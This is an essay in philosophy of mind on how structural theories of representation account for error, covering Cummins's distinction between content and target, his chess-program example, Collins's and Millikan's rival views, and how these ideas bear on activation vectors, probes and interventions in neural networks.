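# Content and target in structural theories of representational error

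## Structural representation and the problem of error

A representation is a physical thing that is about something else. Ink on paper can be about the streets of a city, and most cognitive scientists hold that patterns of brain activity are about places, faces and sounds. Philosophers have long asked what makes one thing about another, since nothing in physics or biology obviously gives a thing meaning. Structural theories of representation explain this at least partly by a special kind of resemblance, in which relations within a state, or between it and other states of its kind, mirror relations in the thing it represents.

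Error is the long-standing problem for structural theories of representation. Much of the debate goes back to *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, in which Cummins (1996) proposed that a state's structure determines what it represents, while its function determines what it should represent. Error is then a mismatch between the two. The debate began with minds and chess programs, but it now also bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers can record and change a network's internal states.

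### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

Philosophers call what does the representing the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. The numerals "7" and "VII" are different vehicles with the same content. The written sentence "roses are red", an example from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is a row of ink marks whose content concerns flowers and their colour. A content also sets a condition that something must meet to fit it. Roses meet the condition if they are red. If they were blue, the sentence would be false, even though the ink would be the same.

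Any theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation. Psychologists cite representations to explain what people and animals do, and they cite incorrect ones to explain failures. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region of the brain, fire according to where the rat is. Shea points out that if they misrepresent its location, the rat will set off in the wrong direction and miss the food. There is also a more basic reason. In a passage Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, Fred Dretske held that a system has something approximating meaning only if it can get things wrong. A state that could never be incorrect would not represent things as being any particular way.

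The causal theory, the simplest theory of content, fails this test. It holds that a state means whatever causes it, much as smoke means fire. Suppose cows normally cause an internal state C, and C means *cow*. One foggy evening, a horse causes C. Most people would call this a mistake. But if C means whatever causes it, and both cows and horses cause it, then C means *cow or horse* and was correct about the horse. The same reasoning makes any other mistake count as correct by adding its cause to the state's content. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement joined by "or"). In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian runs the argument with the animals reversed and concludes that the basic causal formula cannot account for error at all.

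Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter from an earlier book, gave two reasons why counting only *reliable* causes does not help the theory. First, a sufficiently detailed description of the foggy evening will pick out circumstances in which that horse does reliably cause C. Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse has a state that shrews reliably cause, but is still wrong each time.

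Another repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, which excludes fog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists cases that this repair does not exclude. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" in normal conditions may well think of a dog, yet the thought does not mean *question about Fido*. Fodor's own solution was that horses cause C only because cows do, and not the other way round, so the link to cows fixes the meaning. Cummins doubted that this asymmetry always holds. If shrews and mice look alike to someone, whatever breaks one link is likely to break the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from the rest.

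Structural theories appeal partly because they take content to depend on a vehicle's structure rather than its cause. On this view, the wrong cause can bring about a vehicle without changing what it represents. A map of Lyon is still a map of Lyon even if someone took it out of the drawer because they falsely believed they were in Marseille.

### Maps and isomorphism

A *structural representation* is a vehicle that represents something at least partly because relations among its parts, or among vehicles of its kind, mirror relations in that thing. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, gives the example of a map of Europe. Each dot on the map corresponds to one city, and each blue patch to one sea or lake. Relations between dots correspond to relations between cities, so if one dot is above another, the first city is north of the second. The corresponding relations need not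 be of the same kind. On an ocean chart, for example, darker blue can correspond to deeper water, so that "darker than" on the chart mirrors "deeper than" in the ocean.

Sometimes the match holds across a set of vehicles rather than within any one of them. A column of mercury at a given height has no parts that correspond to parts of a temperature, but the possible heights are ordered in the same way as the temperatures they indicate. Facchin calls cases of matching within a single vehicle structural maps and cases of matching across vehicles structural spaces. He argues that philosophers have often conflated the two, which has confused several debates.

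The exact word for a perfect match is *isomorphism*: a one-to-one mapping between two sets that preserves specified relations among their members. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains it with his son's music class. Each child comes with one parent. The children sit in a circle, and the parents sit in a circle in the matching order. Call the children *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and their parents *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The class then satisfies this condition for every child *x*:

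I(f(x)) = g(I(x))

Here *I* maps each child to his or her own parent. The function *f* takes each child to the child on the left, and *g* takes each parent to the parent on the left. On the left-hand side of the equation, *f* takes child *a* to child *b*, and *I* then takes *b* to the parent *B*. On the right-hand side, *I* takes *a* to the parent *A*, and *g* then takes *A* to *B*. Both sides give the same person. If this holds for every child, the mapping preserves the relation "to the left of", so someone can find out which parent sits to the left of *A* by looking at the children.

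Fixing *f* and *g* in advance greatly restricts which mappings count as isomorphisms. Without them, all 24 ways of pairing four children with four adults are isomorphisms in the bare sense. Only four of the 24 preserve the seating order (the pairing of each child with his or her own parent, and the three that shift everyone round by one, two or three places). For ten families, only ten of the 3,628,800 pairings do. Hence Shea's observation that a bare one-to-one mapping is very easy to find, while a mapping that preserves two given structures has to meet a very demanding condition. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan (2021) objects to Cummins that isomorphisms are too easy to find when nobody has said which relations count, and she goes on to argue that the user of a representation fixes its content.

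The class can also illustrate a mismatch. Suppose parents *B* and *C* swap chairs while the children stay put. The child to the left of *a* is still *b*, whose parent is *B*, but the person to the left of *A* is now *C*, so someone who relied on the children to work out the parents' seating would get it wrong. Yet the children's circle still matches the adults' circle perfectly under a different pairing, one that sends *b* to *C* and *c* to *B*. Whether the children's circle is a good or bad guide depends on which pairing counts, and the seating does not determine that.

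### Neural networks and their activation vectors

An artificial neural network is a large numerical function built from *layers*. In the simplest design each layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where *x* is the list of numbers that enters the layer, *W* is a table of adjustable numbers called weights, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and σ is some simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry in the result *h* is the activation of one unit. The whole list is the layer's *activation vector*, and it becomes the input to the next layer. Current language models include further operations, but they too pass activation vectors from layer to layer. A layer with 1,000 units has, at any moment, a state that corresponds to a single point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

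A training algorithm sets the network's weights, using a *loss function* that engineers choose. This is a formula that gives a high number for bad outputs and a low one for good outputs. For a language model, the loss at each step is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the word (or word fragment) that actually came next. The algorithm calculates how a slight change to each weight would change the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so no one specifies what an activation vector in a middle layer should represent, or that it should represent anything.

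Such vectors can nonetheless stand in relations that mirror relations in the world. Suppose researchers give a language model sentences about French cities and record one layer's activation vector at each city's name. They find that the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 3.9 units between the vectors for Paris and Lyon, 2.8 between those for Lyon and Marseille, and 6.6 between those for Paris and Marseille. The cities themselves are about 390, 280 and 660 kilometres apart, so at 100 kilometres per unit the distances between the vectors match those between the cities. Directions can also carry structure. For example, the vectors may shift steadily along one direction the farther north the cities lie.

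In this example the match holds across the whole set of vectors, and no single vector is a map of France. Facchin calls such a set a structural space. He finds the same idea in the work of Paul Churchland, and of Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who hold that the relevant similarity is between the state space of a whole artificial network and the things it has learned to categorise. Shea describes the counterpart in brains, where each neuron's firing rate is one axis of a space and the distance between two points measures how alike two patterns of activity are.

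To look for a pattern of this kind, researchers often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from activation vectors. A probe for latitude might take the form

latitude ≈ w · h + c

which multiplies each activation by a fitted number, adds up the results and adds a constant. The researchers fit *w* and *c* on some cities and test the prediction on others that the probe has not met. A good score on the new cities is evidence that the vectors carry information about latitude, and that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. It is weak evidence that the network makes any use of this information. The probe is the researchers' own addition, and the later layers may ignore the very pattern on which it depends.

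The researchers can address that gap with an *intervention*, in which they stop the computation partway, change the activation vector, and let the remaining layers run. They might shift the vector for Lyon along the direction *w* until the probe predicts the latitude of Lille, then check whether the model's output places Lyon north of Paris. If it does, and a shift of the same size in a random direction has no such effect, the later processing depends on *w* or on something closely tied to it.

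Vehicle and content are easy to confuse because researchers who study the insides of networks use the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In one, features are sometimes things inside the network that weights connect, and sometimes things in the picture, such as a dog's head. In the other, they range from the colour red to directions in activation space. The essay separates the question of content, whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, from the question of vehicle, whether a single unit or a direction across many units does the representing. A researcher could answer the vehicle question completely and still not know which of the two contents is right.

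### The bad map of Paris

Suppose someone tries to draw a map of Paris but puts the Louvre on the wrong bank of the Seine and the Eiffel Tower east of Notre-Dame. Anyone would call the result a bad map of Paris. But if representation is nothing more than isomorphism, the map does not represent Paris at all, because the relations among its marks do not match the relations among the places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* raises the same objection to the simplest structural account of scientific models, that it confuses misrepresentation with non-representation.

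Maps differ in accuracy by degrees, as Cummins stresses in *More about Error*, but allowing a looser match does not settle what a map should be compared with. Saying that a map with two misplaced landmarks still gets most of Paris right assumes that Paris is the place to compare it with, and nothing in the pattern of marks singles Paris out. Even a flawless structure fits more than one thing. The law by which gravity weakens with distance has the same mathematical form as the law for electrostatic attraction, and a pendulum shares its structure with a certain electric circuit. *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* tests a weaker mapping, homomorphism, which preserves relations but need not be one-to-one, and concludes that it too fails to account for misrepresentation.

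If a structure represents whatever it matches, the careless mapmaker's drawing accurately represents any actual or possible city laid out that way, and does not misrepresent Paris. The same problem arises inside a network. If the vectors in the French example had put Lyon north of Paris, they would exactly match some other possible arrangement of cities, so on this view they would represent that arrangement correctly instead of misrepresenting France.

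## Cummins's view: structure fixes content, function fixes target

On Cummins's view, the structure of the bad map of Paris determines what it depicts, which is a city with the Louvre on the wrong bank. But the mapmaker was using it to depict Paris, and this separate fact makes Paris the map's *target*, Cummins's term for what a vehicle is supposed to represent on a given occasion. It is a bad map of Paris because its structure fits a different arrangement of places from the one it was meant to fit. Most philosophers start with a theory of content and then check whether it allows for mistakes, but Cummins started with mistakes, explaining that he was "tired of the disjunction problem".

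### The chess machine

The main example in the book is a chess program, which stores each board position as a table with eight rows and eight columns, POS(row, column). In the endgame that Cummins describes, four entries hold pieces and the other sixty hold 0:

POS(1,7) = k, POS(2,6) = B, POS(3,5) = KN, POS(3,7) = K

The small *k* is black's king, and the capitals are white's bishop, knight and king. Call this position P1. A subroutine named LOOK-AHEAD works out what will happen if black's king moves into the corner, to (1,8). White's pieces would then cover every square around it, so a careless move by white could leave black with no legal move. That is a stalemate, which counts as a draw, and white has two extra pieces and should be playing to win. LOOK-AHEAD therefore considers moving white's king back to (4,6), which frees (2,8) for black's king. Call this sequence of three moves M, and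 the position at the end of it P2. A table for P2 would read:

POS(2,8) = k, POS(2,6) = B, POS(3,5) = KN, POS(4,6) = K

LOOK-AHEAD needs this table to evaluate the move. Instead it builds a table of a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. It therefore computes that M leads to stalemate and rejects the move with white's king.

The table represents P3 accurately, and LOOK-AHEAD correctly evaluates P3 as a stalemate. But the program mistakenly used this table when it needed one of P2. Cummins generalises from this case that producing a vehicle on some occasion is an error when the target on that occasion does not satisfy the vehicle's content. Here the target is P2, but only P3 satisfies the table's content.

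The target explains why the program built a table at that point, since it needed the position after M. It does not explain why the program built a table of P3 in particular. Cummins says that explaining this would require tracing the computation that produced the table.

### Intenders

An *intender* is a mechanism whose function is to represent a particular thing. Cummins's examples include a visual system whose function is to represent the layout of the surroundings, and which may contain smaller intenders for edges and corners. Variables in a computer program are a clearer case. Suppose the chess program has a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, which other parts of the program read whenever a calculation depends on where the pieces now stand. When the program stores a table in this variable, it uses the table to represent the current position, whatever the table contains. The mechanism that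 stores tables there is an intender for the current position. Cummins points out that programmers name variables after their targets.

The intender's function makes the target *the current position, whatever that is*, and the board determines which position that is. If the pieces stand in P1, the target is P1. After the next move, the target is the new position, although nobody has changed the program. So a correct table can become an error without changing, if someone moves a piece and the program fails to update it.

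The same vehicle can also be correct in one intender and an error in another. Cummins imagines Pavlov's dog, Rover, which has learned to expect food when a bell sounds. The bell causes Rover to produce a vehicle that means *food*. This vehicle is correct if the mechanism that produced it has the function of representing the stimulus to expect next, but it is an error if the mechanism's function is to represent the current sound.

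Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, illustrates the distinction with a faulty program of her own. It was meant to average five grades, but it asked for six and gave averages that were too low. The program kept a count that began at 0 and asked for another grade as long as the count was less than or equal to 5, the size of the list, so it ran six rounds (0 through 5). In Cummins's terms, the value 5 is correct when applied to the number of places in the list but an error when applied to the number of the last place, which is 4 if the first place is number 0. For Johnson's sample grades of 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71, the true average is 75.8, but a user who typed a zero at the sixth prompt would have got about 63.2.

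Cummins considers two accounts of what makes something the target. On the first, the target is whatever the system needs to represent in order to succeed. He rejects this because success depends on much else. There may be nothing the system could have represented that would have brought success, and a system can also succeed by luck, as when it misrepresents a move's consequences and so rejects a move that was bad for other reasons. He accepts the second account, on which the target is what the system "expects" to find when it looks up the vehicle. By this he means that the rest of the system is designed to assume that whatever is in CURRENT_POSITION represents the current position, not that the system has a conscious expectation. (He often describes the chess case in terms of what the program "needs", but there the two accounts pick out the same position.) Nobody wrote the variables of a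 trained neural network, so whether anything in one plays the part of CURRENT_POSITION is a further question.

Intenders can also contain other intenders. The program cannot evaluate POSITION_AFTER_M until M has a value, so the intender for the sequence of moves is nested inside the intender for the resulting position. By combining a few variables in this way, a system can have an unlimited number of targets, including many that no designer listed.

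### What structure contributes

The other half of the theory concerns what vehicles represent. On Cummins's definition, as Johnson sets it out, one structure represents another if the two are isomorphic. In the chess program, squares correspond to entries in the table, and the relation of being directly to the right of a square corresponds to the relation of having the same row number as an entry and a column number one higher. The parts of the table also represent things, but only because they belong to the table. The letter *k* represents nothing on its own, but in the entry (1,7) it represents black's king on a particular square because the table as a whole has the same structure as the board.

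This definition does not mention what the program does with the table. Cummins needs this omission because he argues that error requires content and target to vary independently: "Error lives in the gap between target and content." If content determined target, a table of P3 would always have P3 as its target. LOOK-AHEAD would then have represented P3 correctly, and its rejection of a good move would have nothing to do with misrepresentation. If target determined content, any table stored as the position after M would represent P2, and again there would be no error.

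One thing can determine another without matching it. For example, a strange rule might give every table of P3 the target P2. But then that table would be an error every time the program used it, and any vehicle subject to such a rule would be either always correct or always in error. A theory of error has to allow the same vehicle to be correct in some uses and in error in others, so the argument still holds in a slightly weaker form.

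On Cummins's view, a vehicle cannot specify its own target. He imagines one with the content *the Eiffel Tower is my target*. Anyone who reads those words produces something like it, because the language system represents the meaning of the sentence being read. The target is then the meaning of the sentence, not the Eiffel Tower. The target is also distinct from what the vehicle refers to. Someone who looks in a mirror may produce a vehicle that refers to their right hand when the target was their left. Cummins argues that if target and referent were the same, reference could never go wrong.

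Johnson accepts much of this but argues that the definition of content is incomplete, because any structure will match more than one thing. The chess table, for example, matches a mirror-image board equally well if someone counts the columns from the other side. Cummins can't use the target to decide which match counts, even though the intender already picks out a particular board. That would make content depend partly on target, and he says that the theory of content must be independent of target fixation.

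### Applications

Cummins calls the use of a vehicle to represent a target an *application*. Applications have contents of their own:

application content = *f*(vehicle content, target)

The function *f* combines content and target into the claim that the target is as the vehicle represents it. When LOOK-AHEAD applies the table of P3 to the position after M, the application has the content *the position after M is P3*. If another part of the program stored the same table in CURRENT_POSITION, the content would be *the current position is P3*. The table itself has neither of these contents, because it represents a position, which cannot be true or false. Cummins equates an application's correctness with the truth of its content, and error with its falsity.

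Cummins's account is hard to reconcile with Fodor's popular view that believing something means having a mental sentence with that content stored in the part of the mind that handles beliefs. The chess program believes, in whatever sense chess programs believe things, that the position after M is P3, but it need not contain a data structure with that content. It contains a table and a variable, and the belief also depends on how the program is designed to use them. For Cummins, a belief is an application with a certain role. For example, the system can draw inferences from it but does not treat it as a goal.

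Two beliefs can therefore have the same content and different targets. Suppose one person's intender for the contents of the basket produces a vehicle that represents the cat. Another person's intender for the location of the cat produces a vehicle that represents the basket. Both people believe that the cat is in the basket, but different vehicles would count as errors in each case. A vehicle that represents the cat, however good a likeness, would be an error in the second person's intender, because a cat is not a location.

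### True answers that are errors

Cummins argues that a representation can be true and still be in error, and he uses a multiple-choice exam to show why. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily in words or pronounceable non-words than on their own. A student learned both this full finding and a narrower statement that mentions only words, but remembers only the narrower one. The exam asks which option best describes the effect, and the student chooses "letters are more easily recognised in the context of words than alone". This is true, but it is the wrong answer because the target was the full finding.

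Cummins traces the mistake to a single term. When the student stored the statement, the target of one expression was the class of superwords, but the student stored an expression for the class of words. We could not detect this error with any theory of truth, because "words" is neither true nor false. The term correctly refers to words, and it is an error only because the student should have stored an expression for superwords there.

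A representation with false content can also be correct. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes something false to refute it. If the target is the supposition that there is a largest prime number, a vehicle with that content is correct, and one with the true content that there is no largest prime is an error. Goals are similar, since people mostly want things that are not yet the case. Cummins found no English word for the opposite of error in this sense, as "truth" would not do, so he settled on *correctness*.

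Cummins accepts that the student's answer involves a falsehood, namely that this option best describes the effect, since that is the content of the application. But he argues that the truth of an application cannot be worked out from the truth of the vehicle alone, because it also depends on the target. In the exam, the question sets the target.

### Forced errors, accuracy and effectiveness

With content and target apart, Cummins can distinguish errors that a system could have avoided from errors that it could not. In *More about Error* he calls them unforced and forced, terms he borrows from tennis. A system makes a *forced error* in applying a vehicle *r* to a target *t* when:

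1. R is the system's scheme for representing the domain to which *t* belongs;
2. the system applies *r*, which belongs to R, to *t*;
3. no vehicle in R represents *t*.

An *unforced error* meets the same first two conditions, but R does contain a vehicle, other than *r*, that represents *t*. LOOK-AHEAD's mistake was unforced because a table of P2 was available. But the table has no entry for whose turn it is, so if the target included that as well as the position, any table the program built would be a forced error.

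Cummins's examples of inadequate schemes range from geometry to thermometers. The Fahrenheit scale can represent differences in temperature but not ratios. Eighty is twice forty, but measured from absolute zero, something at 80°F is only about 8 per cent hotter than something at 40°F. Many ordinary errors, however, are unforced. A zoologist who knows what voles are can still mistake one for a mouse.

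A third possibility is that a system has an adequate scheme but cannot make full use of it. English grammar allows speakers to put one clause inside another without limit, but people lose track after about three. Cummins thinks some disputes in psychology are about which of these explanations is right. For example, young children make systematic mistakes with arithmetic word problems. Followers of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget say the children lack the means to represent the problem, while their opponents say the children can represent it but process it incorrectly. If the errors are forced, the child has to acquire a new scheme to stop making them, whereas practice may be enough to reduce unforced errors.

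The size of an error is also distinct from its seriousness. A system that represents mass as weight may be far off and still pick the heavier of two nearby objects every time. A mushroom picker can die from a very small error. Cummins therefore separates the *accuracy* of a vehicle, which is how well it fits its target, from its *effectiveness*, which is how well it serves the system on a given occasion or in general. Leaving things out may make an atlas map more effective, since a more accurate map of the same size would be unreadable.

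Cummins's best example is a field mouse that must tell hawks from crows. Suppose that of every 100 large birds overhead, 95 are crows and 5 are hawks. A quick recognition system identifies every hawk but also mistakes 30 of the crows for hawks, so it is right 70 times in 100. A slower system makes only five such mistakes and is right 95 times, but it takes an extra second to decide. The mouse is probably better off with the quick system, because running needlessly does it little harm and a second's delay may do much more. Cummins cautions that it is the recognition system that is effective here. Whenever the bird is in fact a crow, the vehicle for *hawk* is inaccurate, and it is also ineffective because it wastes the mouse's time and energy.

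Cummins refuses to define a correct representation as one that works, because he then could not make the most useful point about the mouse, which is that accuracy sometimes takes more resources than it is worth.

### Rival theories of content as theories of targets

The main rival Cummins has in mind is conceptual role semantics, which holds that a vehicle's content is fixed by the part it plays in a system's inferences and other transitions between states. In the chapter after *More about Error*, he argues that this theory cannot allow for error. According to the theory, what the chess program's table means depends on everything the program does with it, including building it in this situation and then giving up the king's move. But then there is no reason to say the program is playing chess badly. It may be perfectly playing *schess*, a game whose rules make that decision a winning one.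 Any behaviour that looks like evidence of error is better evidence that someone has misinterpreted the program.

A natural response is that only ideal use fixes content, so mistakes do not count. Cummins objects that this is circular, since nobody can set the mistakes aside without first knowing which uses are mistakes. Some philosophers appeal to rationality as an independent standard. But what it is rational for a system to do depends partly on what it can represent, which is the question at issue. Also, some of the most successful representational explanations concern early vision, which nobody assesses as rational or irrational.

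Cummins acknowledges that his opponents have a reply. They can say that readers think they see that the table represents P3 because they know how to read such tables. On this view, the table may represent something different *to the program*, and how the program uses it may be the only evidence of what that is. Cummins concedes that intuition will not persuade anyone who takes this line, so he argues instead from what psychology would lose by accepting it. Millikan, a critic of Cummins's book, describes it as an attempt to say both what cognitive error is and why citing representations helps to explain behaviour. Cummins connects the two answers. Sherlock Holmes will accuse the wrong person if someone gives him false information, even though he reasons perfectly. A person with distorted memories of their parents may plan a disastrous wedding and still be an excellent planner. If use determines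 meaning, it becomes hard to blame the information rather than the reasoning, and hard to explain why the same person plans other events so well.

Four years before the book, Cummins (1992), in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, called conceptual role a plausible theory of targets. What a system does with a vehicle is a good guide to what the vehicle is for. On this diagnosis, conceptual role theorists describe something real, but they mistake targets for content.

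Cummins makes a similar claim about Dretske, who proposed in 1986 that, roughly, a state *d*'s being G means that *w* is F if *d* has the function of indicating the condition of *w* and performs it partly by indicating that *w* is F when *d* is G. A fuel gauge, for example, has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, and it does this partly by pointing to E when the tank is empty. If the needle sticks at E, the gauge means that the tank is empty even when it is full. Error is possible because what the gauge actually indicates can differ from what it has the function of indicating. But for Cummins, what a thing has the function of indicating is its target, so he concludes that Dretske's formula, which was supposed to define content, comes close to defining a target instead.

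Cummins thinks the formula only comes close, for two reasons. First, most representations do not have the function of indicating anything. Second, the formula applies to types of state, whereas only particular uses have targets. The second reason applies to the fuel gauge, where the position E means the same thing every day, but whether the needle should be there depends on how much fuel is in the tank that day.

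### A three-part account of pictures

Philosophers who study pictures face a version of the same problem, and one theory of depiction, the Three-Part Model, uses Cummins's terms but divides content in two. For example, the *singular content* of an early nineteenth-century engraving of the Great Sphinx consists of the individuals it depicts, such as the Sphinx and the pyramid behind it. Its *attributive content* consists of the properties and relations it ascribes to them, such as having no nose or standing in front of a pyramid. Its target is a scene, which in this theory means a place and time in some possible world, seen from a particular viewpoint. The engraving is accurate if those individuals have those properties and relations in that scene.

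The case for distinguishing singular content, attributive content and target comes from two stories about hallucination. In one, an artist sits down at an empty desk to draw what is in front of her. She hallucinates a particular cube that she saw in the garden the day before, and draws it on the desk. The drawing seems to be of that cube, and it is inaccurate. But the cube is not in the target scene, so the target cannot be what makes the drawing a drawing of that cube. The cube's appearance cannot do so either, because other cubes may look the same. The conclusion is that singular content is distinct from both attributive content and target.

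The other story concerns the target. The artist sees the cube on her desk, and the next day she sits in a forest and sets out to draw the trees. She hallucinates the previous day's entire scene and draws the cube on the desk, which is still there exactly as she draws it. Her drawing is very inaccurate as a drawing of the forest, even though the things in it have the properties it gives them, so accuracy must depend on more than that match. An identical drawing made at the desk would have had the same content and been accurate, so content does not determine target.

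The second story supports Cummins, because it shows content and target varying independently in a case that doesn't involve programs. The first is a problem for him, because if a drawing can be *of* one cube rather than its perfect double, its structure does not settle everything it represents. A structural theorist could deny the intuition and say that the drawing represents any cube of that shape equally well. But the intuition is strong, and we have it about the bad map of Paris too. For Cummins, the map's content is an arrangement, and any city laid out that way would satisfy it. In the three-part account, the Louvre itself is part of the content, so a city with the same layout but without the Louvre would not satisfy it.

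The two accounts also differ over what a target is. Cummins usually treats it as the content that a vehicle ought to have had. In the Three-Part Model, it is the scene against which someone should check the picture, which can differ from what the artist meant to express. For example, a skilled artist with a poor memory may draw exactly what she meant to and still produce a picture that looks nothing like the place.

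The scene also doesn't have to be real. If a client asks an architect what a house would look like with an extra floor, the drawing's target is a set of possible scenes, and the drawing is accurate if it fits at least one of them. P2 is this kind of target, since it appears on the board only if the players make the moves. The model covers only pictures that someone uses to convey information, and a doodle has no target.

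### The structural preservation theory

Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, thinks that Cummins was right to want two theories but drew the wrong distinction. A name such as "Johnny" or a predicate such as "has green hair" is neither true nor false by itself, and only someone who combines them can say something false. So Collins argues that a state can represent falsely only if its content has two parts, one that picks out a subject and one that attributes a property to it. He calls these *f-reference* and *f-predication*, where *f* stands for "fundamental", to avoid suggesting that mental states are made of words. The two parts need not be separate pieces of the vehicle. For example, a ship with yellow fever on board can fly a plain yellow flag. The flag's colour means *has yellow fever*, and the mast it hangs from shows which ship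 has it.

In Collins's *structural preservation theory*, different facts determine what a state f-refers to and what it f-predicates. A perceptual state f-refers to whatever caused it on that occasion, and a state that guides action f-refers to whatever it brings about. What a state f-predicates depends on a mapping between a system of related states inside the organism and another outside it. This mapping preserves the relations among the states, roughly as an isomorphism does.

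Collins tests the theory on recordings from single brain cells in macaques that were comparing vibrations. As a simplified example, suppose that faster vibrations make a cell fire faster, so that the firing rates have the same order as the frequencies. A vibration of 20 cycles per second then produces the firing rate that the mapping pairs with 25. The resulting state refers to that vibration because the vibration caused it, but it wrongly represents the frequency as 25.

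The same treatment works for the horse in the fog. The horse caused state C, so C is about the horse, but C represents it as a cow. The disjunction problem does not arise, because the cause determines only what the state is about, not what the state represents it as. Collins holds that a state cannot be wrong in what it is about, since it either refers to something or fails to refer. He therefore recognises two kinds of error. A state can represent falsely, as C does, or it can fail to represent at all, like a heart that does not pump but is still a heart.

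Collins's complaint about Cummins seems overstated. Brian Cantwell Smith read Cummins as saying that a system is directed at its targets, and that its vehicles represent those targets as being some way. Collins calls this reading too charitable, but the chess example supports Smith's reading. The application *the position after M is P3* has a subject, which the intender supplies, and something like a predicate, which the table supplies. Cummins combines the two in the application, whereas Collins does so in the content of the state.

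Collins and Cummins disagree more deeply about what determines the subject, which Collins takes to be a cause and Cummins a function. When the bell rings and Rover produces the vehicle for *food*, the cause is the bell. If this is an ordinary perceptual state, Collins has to say that it misrepresents the bell as food. Cummins can say that it correctly represents what is coming next, which is a better description of a dog that has learned something. The position after M is even harder for a causal account. Nobody has made the moves, so P2 has not caused anything, and since the program rejects the move, it will not bring P2 about either. Collins can fairly reply that his theory is about basic states of living things, which a chess program does not have. But animals plan too, and a theory of error will eventually have to cover mistakes about things that never happen.

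Even in Collins's theory, structure alone does not settle a state's content. More than one mapping between the firing rates and the frequencies may preserve the relations between them. Collins appeals to biological function to choose among these mappings. Following Millikan, he holds that the right mapping is the one that the states have the function of bearing to the world.

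## Millikan's view: the consumer fixes content

Ruth Millikan built a theory from isomorphism and function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), twelve years before Cummins's book. She agrees with Cummins that error is a failure to match what a vehicle ought to match, but she denies that the vehicle has a content independent of how the system reads it. For Millikan, content depends on the vehicle's *consumer*, the part of the system that reads the vehicle and acts on it. Evolution or learning has shaped the consumer to read vehicles by a certain rule, and that rule determines what each vehicle represents.

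### Functions, producers and consumers

A theory of this kind must explain how natural things can have functions although nobody designed them. On Millikan's historical account, the *proper function* of a heart is, roughly, whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so led to more hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most people who explain content through functions understand a thing's function in this way, as what natural selection or some similar process selected it for. Such theories are usually called *teleosemantics*.

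A thing can have a proper function even if nothing exactly like it has existed before. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, in their *Introduction* (2013) to a volume of essays on Millikan, give the example of a chameleon, whose colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching its skin to the surface it is sitting on. On an unfamiliar surface, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, which it derives from the mechanism. Millikan needs such derived functions because many representations are also new.

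Representations have a *producer* as well as a consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers that hear the slap take cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are consumers. Taking cover helped earlier beavers only if there was danger to escape, so the slap represents danger. Escape also required oxygen, but the slap does not represent oxygen, because the time and place of slaps vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything about oxygen.

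Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same analysis to monkeys with three alarm calls. They run into trees when they hear one, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear the third. These are good responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive.

### The bee dance

Millikan's main example is the dance of a honeybee that has found nectar. The dance has an angle to the vertical, which corresponds to the angle between the direction of the nectar and the direction of the sun:

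angle of nectar from the sun = angle of dance from the vertical

The consumers are the watching bees, whose internal mechanisms turn the angle of a dance into a direction of flight. In the past, these mechanisms led bees to nectar when it lay where the equation puts it, so the equation gives the dances their content. If a bee dances at 40° when the nectar is at 60°, the dance is false. It represents nectar at 40°, because that is where the nectar must be for the watchers' mechanisms to work as they did in the past. A rule that added 20° to every dance would make this one true, but bees do not read dances that way.

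The rule also covers dances that no bee has ever performed. Shea imagines that, by chance, no bee has ever danced at 84°, yet the first dance at that angle would still represent nectar at 84° from the sun. The location varies from dance to dance, but every dance is about nectar, the hive and the sun. A dance is both a report and an instruction, since it represents where the nectar is and has the function of sending other bees there.

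Millikan holds that a dance's content does not depend on how the dance came about. In her argument, as Ryder and colleagues report it, someone infers from misleading evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and by chance he is. The belief carries no information about where Dennett is, but it is true, and whatever uses it will work as well as if the evidence had been good. Millikan concludes that selection favours mechanisms that produce true representations, regardless of how they do so.

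The theory can give surprising results when the producer responds to one thing and the consumer needs another. In Paul Pietroski's example, a creature responds to the light at dawn with an internal state. This state helps the creature only because the light is linked to the absence of predators, so on Millikan's theory it means something like "no predators this way", although the creature detects only light. Millikan's reply seems fair. She says that many ordinary representations are about things that do not cause them. For instance, tomorrow's events can't cause a belief about tomorrow, but the belief and the events can share a cause. She also thinks the example sounds wrong partly because it attributes to the whole creature a content that belongs to a mechanism inside it.

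### Where Millikan and Cummins part

In her review of Cummins's book, Millikan suggests reading "isomorph" wherever he writes "representation". An isomorph can match many things without being about any of them. Millikan calls an isomorph that has the function of matching a particular thing an *intentional icon*, and gives it the same content that Cummins gives an application. Up to this point, she says, they differ only in how they use the word "representation". They also share a view of function, at least in outline. According to Ryder and colleagues, Cummins once argued that only artefacts have functions in the sense of things they ought to do. But by 1996 he was relying on such functions to fix targets, and Millikan takes him to be drawing on theories like hers.

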